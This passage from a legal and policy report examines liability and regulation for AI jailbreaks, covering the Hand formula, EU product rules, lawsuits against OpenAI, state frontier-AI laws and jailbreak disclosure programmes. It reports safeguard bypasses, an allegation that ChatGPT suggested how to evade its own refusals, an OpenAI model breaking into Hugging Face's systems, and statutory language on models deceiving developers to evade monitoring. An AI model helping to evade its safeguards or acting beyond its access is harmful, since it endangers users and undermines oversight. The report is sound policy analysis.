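which is nearly four times the cost, so leaving the safeguard out looks careless.

But the burden also includes the safeguard's cost to legitimate users. If the service handles 10 billion exchanges a year and the safeguard wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, it blocks 5 million harmless requests. If each blocked request wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the total burden rises to $7 million and the safeguard is barely worth having. Above $1.10 per blocked request, it costs more than it saves. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the break-even point would be 11 cents. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to its alternatives partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

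The formula doesn't require a perfect safeguard. If spending another $2 million would cut the remaining chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.3%, it would reduce the expected harm by only $1 million, and a reasonable developer could decline. A court using this test would demand less than the unbreakable guardrails that some officials reportedly wanted for Fable 5.

The calculation changes if attackers can turn to models with weaker safeguards. If four-fifths of the attackers whom a safeguard stops would get the same help from a competitor's model, the safeguard reduces the chance of harm by only 0.3 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1.5 million, less than the safeguard costs. A court might well reject this argument, because it would let every developer excuse its weak safeguards by pointing to someone else's. Hand ruled in 1932 that tugboat owners could be negligent for not carrying radios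 even though few tugs had them, so following industry practice is not a complete defence.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows P, the annual chance of a disaster. The tests described earlier measure success rates, hours and dollars, not this probability. In practice, judges and juries rarely do this calculation. They consider what similar companies do, what the developer knew, and what safety laws and regulators require, which the next section covers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that negligence is hard to prove while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. He still thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security.

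### Does the attacker's crime let the developer off?

A defendant can sometimes escape liability if someone else's later act was a "superseding cause", meaning that courts treat it as the real cause of the harm. An unforeseeable crime can be a superseding cause. But if the missing precaution should have prevented that crime, the defendant usually remains liable. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock after several burglaries can't avoid liability for the next one by blaming the burglar.

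Safeguards against jailbreaks exist to stop deliberate misuse, so a developer can hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable, even if it could not have predicted the particular attacker or the exact prompt. The effort an attack took may still matter, mainly because an easier attack is better evidence of weak safeguards. A court is more likely to blame the developer for a jailbreak that cost $58 to find than for one that took an expert 100 hours.

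The injured person also has to show that better safeguards would probably have prevented the harm. In the first example above, the safeguard cut the chance of harm from 2% to 0.5%. If the harm happens without the safeguard, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented it is

(2% − 0.5%) ÷ 2% = 75%

which meets the usual standard of more likely than not. Now suppose the safeguard would have cut the chance only to 1.2%. It would still have saved an expected $4 million for $2 million, so leaving it out was careless (ignoring false positives). But the chance that it would have prevented this particular harm is only 40%. Without better evidence, the victim loses, even though the developer was at fault. Logs that show what the attacker asked and how the model replied could supply that evidence.

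Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to understand how an AI system works internally to assign liability. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for models that clearly violate legitimate expectations of safety, under which a jury could hear the case without further evidence that the developer was careless.

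This reasoning works better for plain safeguard failures than for jailbreaks. When a model gives dangerous help to someone who openly asks for it, the failure is probably one that careful developers can avoid. A successful jailbreak is much weaker evidence that the developer was careless, because expert testers have broken even the most carefully protected systems.

### Product liability and safer designs

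In a product-liability case, the court examines the product more than the company's conduct. Manufacturers are liable for injuries caused by a defect. The most relevant kind here is a design defect, which affects every copy of the product. In many US states, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Some states allow or prefer a test based on how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be.

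American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a claim over a chatbot app could go ahead to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its messages. A claim about a missing classifier fits the design category fairly well. Ramakrishnan still sees gaps in product liability, including for models that a company uses only internally.

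A plaintiff could point to a competitor's classifier to prove that a safer design existed. Anthropic's published method adds only about 1% to a model's computation, so a developer couldn't easily argue that such a defence was impossible or unaffordable. The plaintiff's case would be stronger if the attack that led to the injury failed against a competitor's model.

Another developer's stronger classifier doesn't by itself prove that the defendant's product was defective. The classifier may depend on a particular model, or may have become available only after the defendant released its product. A court should also compare the whole designs, including the harmless requests they block. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, initially blocked requests on almost all of biology. A competitor could reasonably refuse to block that much and still owe its users a less drastic safeguard.

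Manufacturers also have to design for misuse they can foresee. Car makers know that some drivers will speed, so they can't design only for drivers who obey the limit. A publicly known jailbreak similarly makes misuse foreseeable, and a private report to the developer may be better evidence because it shows the company knew about the problem. A developer that leaves a reported jailbreak working for months is in a worse position than one whose safeguards are bypassed by a new technique. Rapid retraining, described earlier, makes long delays harder to justify.

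### The European Union's new rules

In the European Union, rules much more favourable to injured people apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and its definition of a product includes software.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes clear that its rules cover AI systems, including those used through the cloud, and treats their providers as manufacturers. The rules exclude information as such, so a publisher isn't liable under them for the contents of an e-book. A developer might argue that a chatbot's dangerous answer is also just information, but the injured person would reply that the defective product is the system that generated it.

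Only natural persons, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of property or data, with exclusions for professional use. In the ransomware example, the patient could sue over the injury, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its network. Financial loss alone doesn't qualify, so these rules would do little for most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

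Products already on the market, including models released before 9 December, stay under the old rules from 1985. That changes if an update alters a model's purpose or safety risks so substantially that the law treats it as a new product. The courts may have to decide whether a developer that constantly updates a chatbot is still selling the same product.

### When is a jailbroken model defective under the EU rules?

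The injured person has to show that the model lacked the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. The European Union says foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", but its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children, which are both very different from a criminal spending days attacking a chatbot.

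Another part of the preamble helps victims more. It says that when a third party exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability that made the product less safe than the public could expect, the manufacturer's liability should not be reduced because of the third party's actions. Jailbreaking a model resembles exploiting such a vulnerability, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective. A system that anyone can bypass with a public technique is probably defective, but this is much less clear for a system that only a few experts have ever bypassed.

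A developer can't avoid liability simply by warning users that its safeguards are imperfect. But under the directive, a better product on the market doesn't by itself prove a defect, so a competitor's better classifier is only limited evidence of one here too. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage does so. That could matter for a company that sells a guard model as a safety product, because buyers use it mainly to stop harmful output.

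European Union law helps injured people prove their claims. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant material, which might include conversation logs, classifier scores and red-teaming results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

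In technically complex cases, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that each is likely but would be excessively difficult to prove. Under the preamble, a claimant needn't explain how the AI system works to establish this difficulty. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. A patient would therefore not have to reconstruct the computations behind a missed jailbreak, but would still need evidence connecting the model's help to the injury.

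### Control after release, and the state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect results from software within the manufacturer's control, or from a missing update that was necessary for safety. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of the software, so it can't excuse a jailbreak discovered in March by showing that nobody knew of it when the model launched in January.

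Under the state-of-the-art defence, the developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, either at launch or while the product remained under its control. Proving that the company itself didn't know about the defect is not enough.

The success of a developer's defence that a defect could not have been discovered depends on what the court calls the defect. If it is one unusual jailbreak, the developer might show that no test available at the time would have found it. If it is the model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks, the defence fails because the whole industry already knows about that. The defence concerns whether a defect could be discovered, not whether anyone could fix it. The fact that nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak is more relevant to how much safety the public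 can expect. Countries may also remove the defence for some products.

When an attacker shares the blame, the amount a developer owes can depend heavily on which law applies. Suppose a court awards a victim $10 million and finds the attacker 90% responsible and the developer 10%. In some US states, the developer might owe only its share, $1 million, leaving the victim to pursue an attacker who may have no money. Under the EU directive, a third party's actions don't reduce what the developer owes, so the victim could collect the full $10 million from the developer. The developer could then try to recover some of it from the attacker under national law.

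A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. But the developer can't use contract terms to limit its liability towards the injured person, so a jailbreak disclaimer in its terms of service would have no effect on these claims.

### Which countries have adopted the directive?

EU countries must put the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement on the new law. The law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

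Austria is late in writing the EU directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the public consultation on the draft law ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. People usually can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so someone injured in Austria might at first have to rely on the older law, even if someone with the same injury in Germany could use the new one.

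The European Commission also proposed separate rules in 2022 to help people sue over AI harms, but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to bring them back. Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argues that the EU's existing AI Act is enough. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but those fines don't compensate victims.

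### Raine v. OpenAI and the terms-of-use defence

The best-known American case over safeguards is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had released the model after too little safety testing. They argue mainly that the safeguards themselves failed and that the product should have protected a vulnerable teenager.

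In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. Its terms banned users from bypassing safeguards and required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. The company also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself gave him the idea for getting past its refusals.

If they can prove this, the terms-of-use defence looks weak. A company can foresee that a distressed teenager will break its rules, and no contract term can fix a product that suggests how to avoid its own safeguards. The defence would be stronger against an adult who spent weeks deliberately defeating a well-designed system and then sued over the result. It has little force against a stranger injured by a jailbreaker, because the stranger neither agreed to the terms nor broke them.

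The case is one of many. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen earlier complaints against OpenAI in California. Courts have combined many of these into one coordinated proceeding. The group and its partners filed four more on 14 October 2026. In a statement on three of them, Tech Justice Law (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other users' mental health.

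### The state lawsuits

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They coordinated their complaints but filed them in separate state courts. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children. They cite violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and delusions, mostly as examples of safeguards failing without being bypassed. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also describe some guardrails as easy to circumvent in their complaints, so bypasses are a secondary part of the cases.

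The table shows how the main allegations relate to jailbreaks.

| Lawsuit | Main allegation | Jailbreak or plain failure? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged a teenager who died | Mainly plain failure, but OpenAI's defence relies on a bypass |
| Florida State University suit | ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting | Plain failure |
| California man with bipolar disorder | A lack of safeguards deepened his delusions | Plain failure |
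| Eight states' suits | OpenAI misled the public about safety | Mainly plain failure, with some claims about easy bypasses |

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports the California man's suit. None of these cases would easily let a court decide what a developer owes a stranger injured with the help of a sophisticated jailbreak. But they could settle preliminary points, such as whether a chatbot is a product and how much testing is reasonable before release.

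A claim that a company misled the public depends on both the quality of its safeguards and what it said about them. A developer that admits experts can jailbreak its model may be safer from such a claim than one with better safeguards that advertises them as unbreakable. Honest advertising doesn't protect a company from negligence claims, though, and a record of known weaknesses can help a plaintiff prove that the company should have acted.

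Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies on them to find those risks. If a company's own red-teamers discover a universal jailbreak, the finding helps the company fix the model but could also be used against it in court. He concludes that lawsuits can't replace regulation that makes companies investigate and has government institutions or neutral experts check their work.

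### The case for strict liability

Some lawyers think liability shouldn't depend on whether anyone was careless. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite. Even a careful blasting company can't remove all the risk, so the law makes it pay for the harm it causes regardless of its precautions. Porcaro thinks the same rule should apply to advanced AI because no guardrail can fully remove the risks it creates for digital infrastructure.

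His main example is the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. That wasn't a jailbreak, but his argument also covers jailbreaks. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for the whole loss. Judges and juries would then not have to use the latest research to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

The earlier $500 million example shows what would change. Without the safeguard, a strictly liable developer expects to pay 2% × $500 million = $10 million a year in compensation. With the safeguard, it expects to pay

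$2 million + (0.5% × $500 million) = $4.5 million

so it has a financial reason to install the safeguard without any court deciding what is reasonable. Under negligence, the developer would also install it, to avoid being careless, but would pay only the $2 million. Victims would bear the other $2.5 million in expected harm. In this example, the two rules lead to the same safeguard, but strict liability makes the developer pay for accidents that remain even after it has been careful.

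Strict liability could also change whether the developer releases the model. If the developer expects to earn only $3 million a year from the release, it would go ahead under negligence but not under strict liability. Withholding the model is better if it would do little good for anyone else, but worse if it would bring the public large benefits that the developer can't charge for.

### The case against strict liability

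Strict liability could lead developers to block too many legitimate requests. Suppose a wider safety margin would prevent $1 million in expected harm but cost legitimate users $5 million in blocked work. A developer could reasonably leave it out under the Hand formula. But strict liability would make the developer pay for all the harm, which would encourage it to add the margin anyway if it lost little income from the blocked users. This supports Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence, although competition would limit the problem if users could easily switch to another model.

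Existing legal doctrine is another obstacle to strict liability. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally reserved it for risks of physical harm, while many cyberattacks cause only financial loss or data theft. Courts also usually exclude common activities, and more than a billion people now use AI. A court might still distinguish everyday chatbot use from developing a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

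Strict liability also can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. If a disaster causes $500 billion in damage and the developer has $50 billion, the developer can pay for only a tenth of the harm, so the threat of liability is much too small to deter it properly. Negligence has the same limit when a careless company can't pay the full damages. Kahn reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, the chatbot company in the *Garcia* case, had filed for bankruptcy. Requiring companies to carry insurance could help with ordinary claims, but no insurer could easily cover the largest disasters.

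Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to provide the finished service itself.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, avoids some of these objections with a model bill that would apply strict liability only to catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and developers couldn't argue in their defence that the model had acted on its own. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues that victims, deployers and insurers can't absorb catastrophic losses. Negligence and product liability would still govern ordinary cases, but the bill covers the cases in which companies are least likely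 to be able to pay.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

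Strict liability is easiest to defend for rare, severe physical harm where a substantial risk remains even when developers are careful. For ordinary misuse of a general-purpose chatbot, negligence seems the better rule, because it lets courts credit a company for good safeguards and consider the people those safeguards inconvenience. Negligence would work better if courts had reliable test results and knew what competent developers normally do.

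### Suing the jailbreakers

The person who uses a jailbreak to hurt someone is usually the most blameworthy party and can face both criminal charges and a lawsuit from the victim. The developer can also sue. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. It alleged that members had used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others. Some buyers used it to make fake intimate images of celebrities.

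The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A victim may prefer to sue the developer because attackers like these can be hard to identify, can live beyond the court's practical reach and can have too little money to pay for the harm. Microsoft's suit was more useful for disrupting the operation than it would have been for compensating the people in the images.

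The case also doesn't establish that every jailbreak is illegal. Using stolen credentials is a familiar form of computer misuse, but someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account has permission to use it and is breaking the developer's rules about how. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the main federal hacking law narrowly, holding that misusing information a person is entitled to obtain doesn't by itself violate the ban on exceeding authorised access. A developer may therefore have a stronger claim for breach of contract than for hacking, and banning the account will often be quicker than suing.

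Developers also have reason to be selective about whom they sue. Researchers who test safeguards in good faith may send the same prompts as criminals, and a threat of legal action could discourage them from reporting their findings. Microsoft's case avoids this problem because it concerns stolen access and a business that sold it.

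## What must developers do by law, and who may check their safeguards?

Laws in the European Union and California already require the largest AI developers to manage the risk of catastrophic misuse, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. None of these laws sets a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks, such as a maximum attack success rate. The American laws mainly require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. EU law also lets a regulator inspect a model and order better safeguards.

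### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means risks that only the most capable models pose. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these rules assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

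A company has to notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. It must also reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and test the model, including with adversarial attacks. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can also show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

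Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a company decides in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable and which safeguards each level of risk requires. It must confirm this framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risk again. The Code requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough under adversarial pressure, and it gives jailbreaking as an example.

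The Code sets no numerical threshold for "robust enough". The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the Code, appropriate measures will also often have to be at least state of the art. A company with nothing like the classifiers described earlier might struggle to meet that standard.

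The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical talks with companies. If talks aren't enough, it can demand information, get access to a model for testing, require new safeguards, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

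The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The Commission planned to continue its talks with companies after August and perhaps intensify them. Much of the early enforcement may therefore happen in private, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge how strict the AI Office is.

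The office may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, tests released models for the office.

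### The three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

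All three laws focus on catastrophic risk. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

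The supervision condition leaves out many cyber jailbreaks. If a criminal jailbreaks a model and personally directs it through an attack on a power grid, the model has human supervision, so even a billion-dollar attack may not count. An attack that a jailbroken agent carries out alone fits the definition better. The condition doesn't apply to help with weapons, but information doesn't count if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

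A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before release. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require it to involve any.

| Law | Applies from | Main duty on safeguards | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
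| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
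| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 | Publish and follow a framework, with yearly audits | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalties in the table apply only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest ones. Bad publicity may therefore deter a developer more than the penalty.

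New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and help pay for supervision. The statement covers ownership and contact details rather than safeguards. A company that operates without one can be liable for $1,000 a day.

### Who checks that developers follow their plans?

California doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its safeguards. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A draft described by the California State Assembly would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require any. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped audits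 and protection for whistleblowers.

Illinois went further by requiring a yearly audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as the main difference from the other two laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, apart from the auditor's fee, which can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict note-taking.

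The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must explain any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. An audit could reveal that a developer promised regular red-teaming and didn't do it.

An audit may not catch weak safeguards, because the auditor checks compliance with the law and the law doesn't require the auditor to attack the model. If a developer's plan calls for 100 hours of red-teaming, an auditor could confirm that the testing took place without learning whether a better team would have found a universal jailbreak in seven hours. An organisation like AISI or FAR.AI has to test the system to find that out.

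California and Illinois also protect employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Outside researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement don't get this protection, even if they know about a jailbreak that poses the same danger.

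### Voluntary federal testing and pre-emption

Federal review of models before release is voluntary under the executive order of 2 June 2026, but developers may hesitate to refuse it after the export controls on Fable 5.

Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, AISI and private organisations to red-team its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. AISI's record shows that voluntary testing can be very thorough. The European Commission's drafting experts cited AISI as a model for recruiting technical staff, though AISI has no regulations to enforce. The weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer with poor safeguards can keep the testers out or ignore their findings.

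A federal law could also override the state laws (pre-emption). Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York's governor first signed the act in December 2025. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, which takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a successful court challenge.

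The order didn't stop New York from finalising its law in March 2026 or Illinois from passing a stricter one in July. California's law, SB 53, remains in force, but it states that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. All three states also have a way for developers to meet the incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if the federal rules also required independent audits.

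### Must a developer report a universal jailbreak that has harmed nobody?

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, tells the developer, and nobody has used it to do harm. The three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which has to be one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
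- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three require harm. The fourth is about a model deceiving its developer, but in a jailbreak a person gets past the model's safeguards. So none of the three laws requires the developer to report this jailbreak.

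New York originally passed a rule that might have covered it. The first version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would arguably have qualified. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced this definition with the narrower one above.

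New York could still restore such a rule without passing another law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new state office that enforces it consider additional reporting requirements. A regulation could, for example, require developers to report any universal jailbreak that an independent expert has confirmed.

A developer's published framework may also give it an indirect duty to act. If the framework promises to notify a government or fix serious jailbreaks within a set time, the developer can face a penalty for breaking that promise. All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer that knew about the jailbreak but kept claiming that nobody could bypass its biology safeguards would be taking a greater legal risk than if it stayed silent.

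The EU comes closest to requiring developers to report jailbreaks. A jailbreak that causes no harm probably isn't a "serious incident" under the AI Act. But a company that has signed the Code must reassess a model and update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the risks being acceptable has been materially undermined. A universal jailbreak could well meet this condition if that case relied on nobody being able to get detailed help with weapons. But the company makes the first judgement, and the Code doesn't say that every universal jailbreak qualifies.

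So in the United States, the government would hear about this jailbreak only if the developer or the researcher chose to tell it. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but that is a voluntary commitment by one company.

### Should the law set a minimum level of robustness?

Requiring developers to follow their own plans gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one company promises that experts will need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, while another promises only "appropriate safeguards". If an expert finds a universal jailbreak for each system in seven hours, the first company may have violated its plan and the second probably hasn't, even though their safeguards are equally weak.

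A fixed legal minimum would treat the two companies alike, but it would be hard to write because it would have the weaknesses of whichever measure it used, such as expert hours or attack success rates. A number that was sensible in 2026 might also be too weak a year later.

Lawmakers could instead set minimum standards for testing and repair. They could require an independent team to attack each new frontier model for a set time and report the results to a regulator, and require the developer to respond to confirmed universal jailbreaks by a deadline. This would avoid relying on one score and give auditors something more useful to check than whether a company followed its own plan. It would cost more, and a government would need enough skilled testers, which the EU already seems to lack.

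### How can an outsider report a jailbreak?

The usual channel is a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any specific route for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into either company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then judges the report against criteria that the researcher can't see.

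The confidentiality agreements have no end date. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic has a much more open channel for cyber jailbreaks, which it set up on the security platform HackerOne after the dispute over Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak of that model without signing an NDA. They can also tell other affected companies, and they can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay people for reports. It shows that a developer can handle such reports without permanent secrecy, at least for cyberattacks.

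Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, offer less, and exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google points people to its products' feedback buttons, which have no way to describe a technique and give no assurance that anyone will act. SpaceXAI has an email address for reports about its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

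Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as in the retraining experiments by Peng and colleagues. Both points are partly right, because a developer can often block a reported technique quickly, but nobody knows how to fix the general weakness that lets people keep finding new ones.

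### Account bans and legal protection for researchers

Testing a safeguard usually means asking the model for prohibited content, which breaks the developer's terms of use. Researchers who do this without permission could lose their accounts or be sued. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the company has excluded them from its reporting programme.

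*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Without the second promise, a developer could still stop researchers' work by closing their accounts. It is difficult to tell researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers, so the paper suggests that trusted institutions such as universities could vet people in advance.

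The EU's Code already includes a limited version of this protection. Companies that sign it agree to give some independent evaluators access to their models, and not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules, including the company's responsible disclosure policy. This protects only evaluators the company has accepted, so it doesn't cover others who find jailbreaks.

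Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it isn't clear that getting a chatbot to produce prohibited text counts as security research. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 have no safe harbour for outside researchers. A state could add one that protected researchers from both lawsuits and account bans if they reported their findings promptly and kept dangerous details private.

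### The case for a new disclosure system

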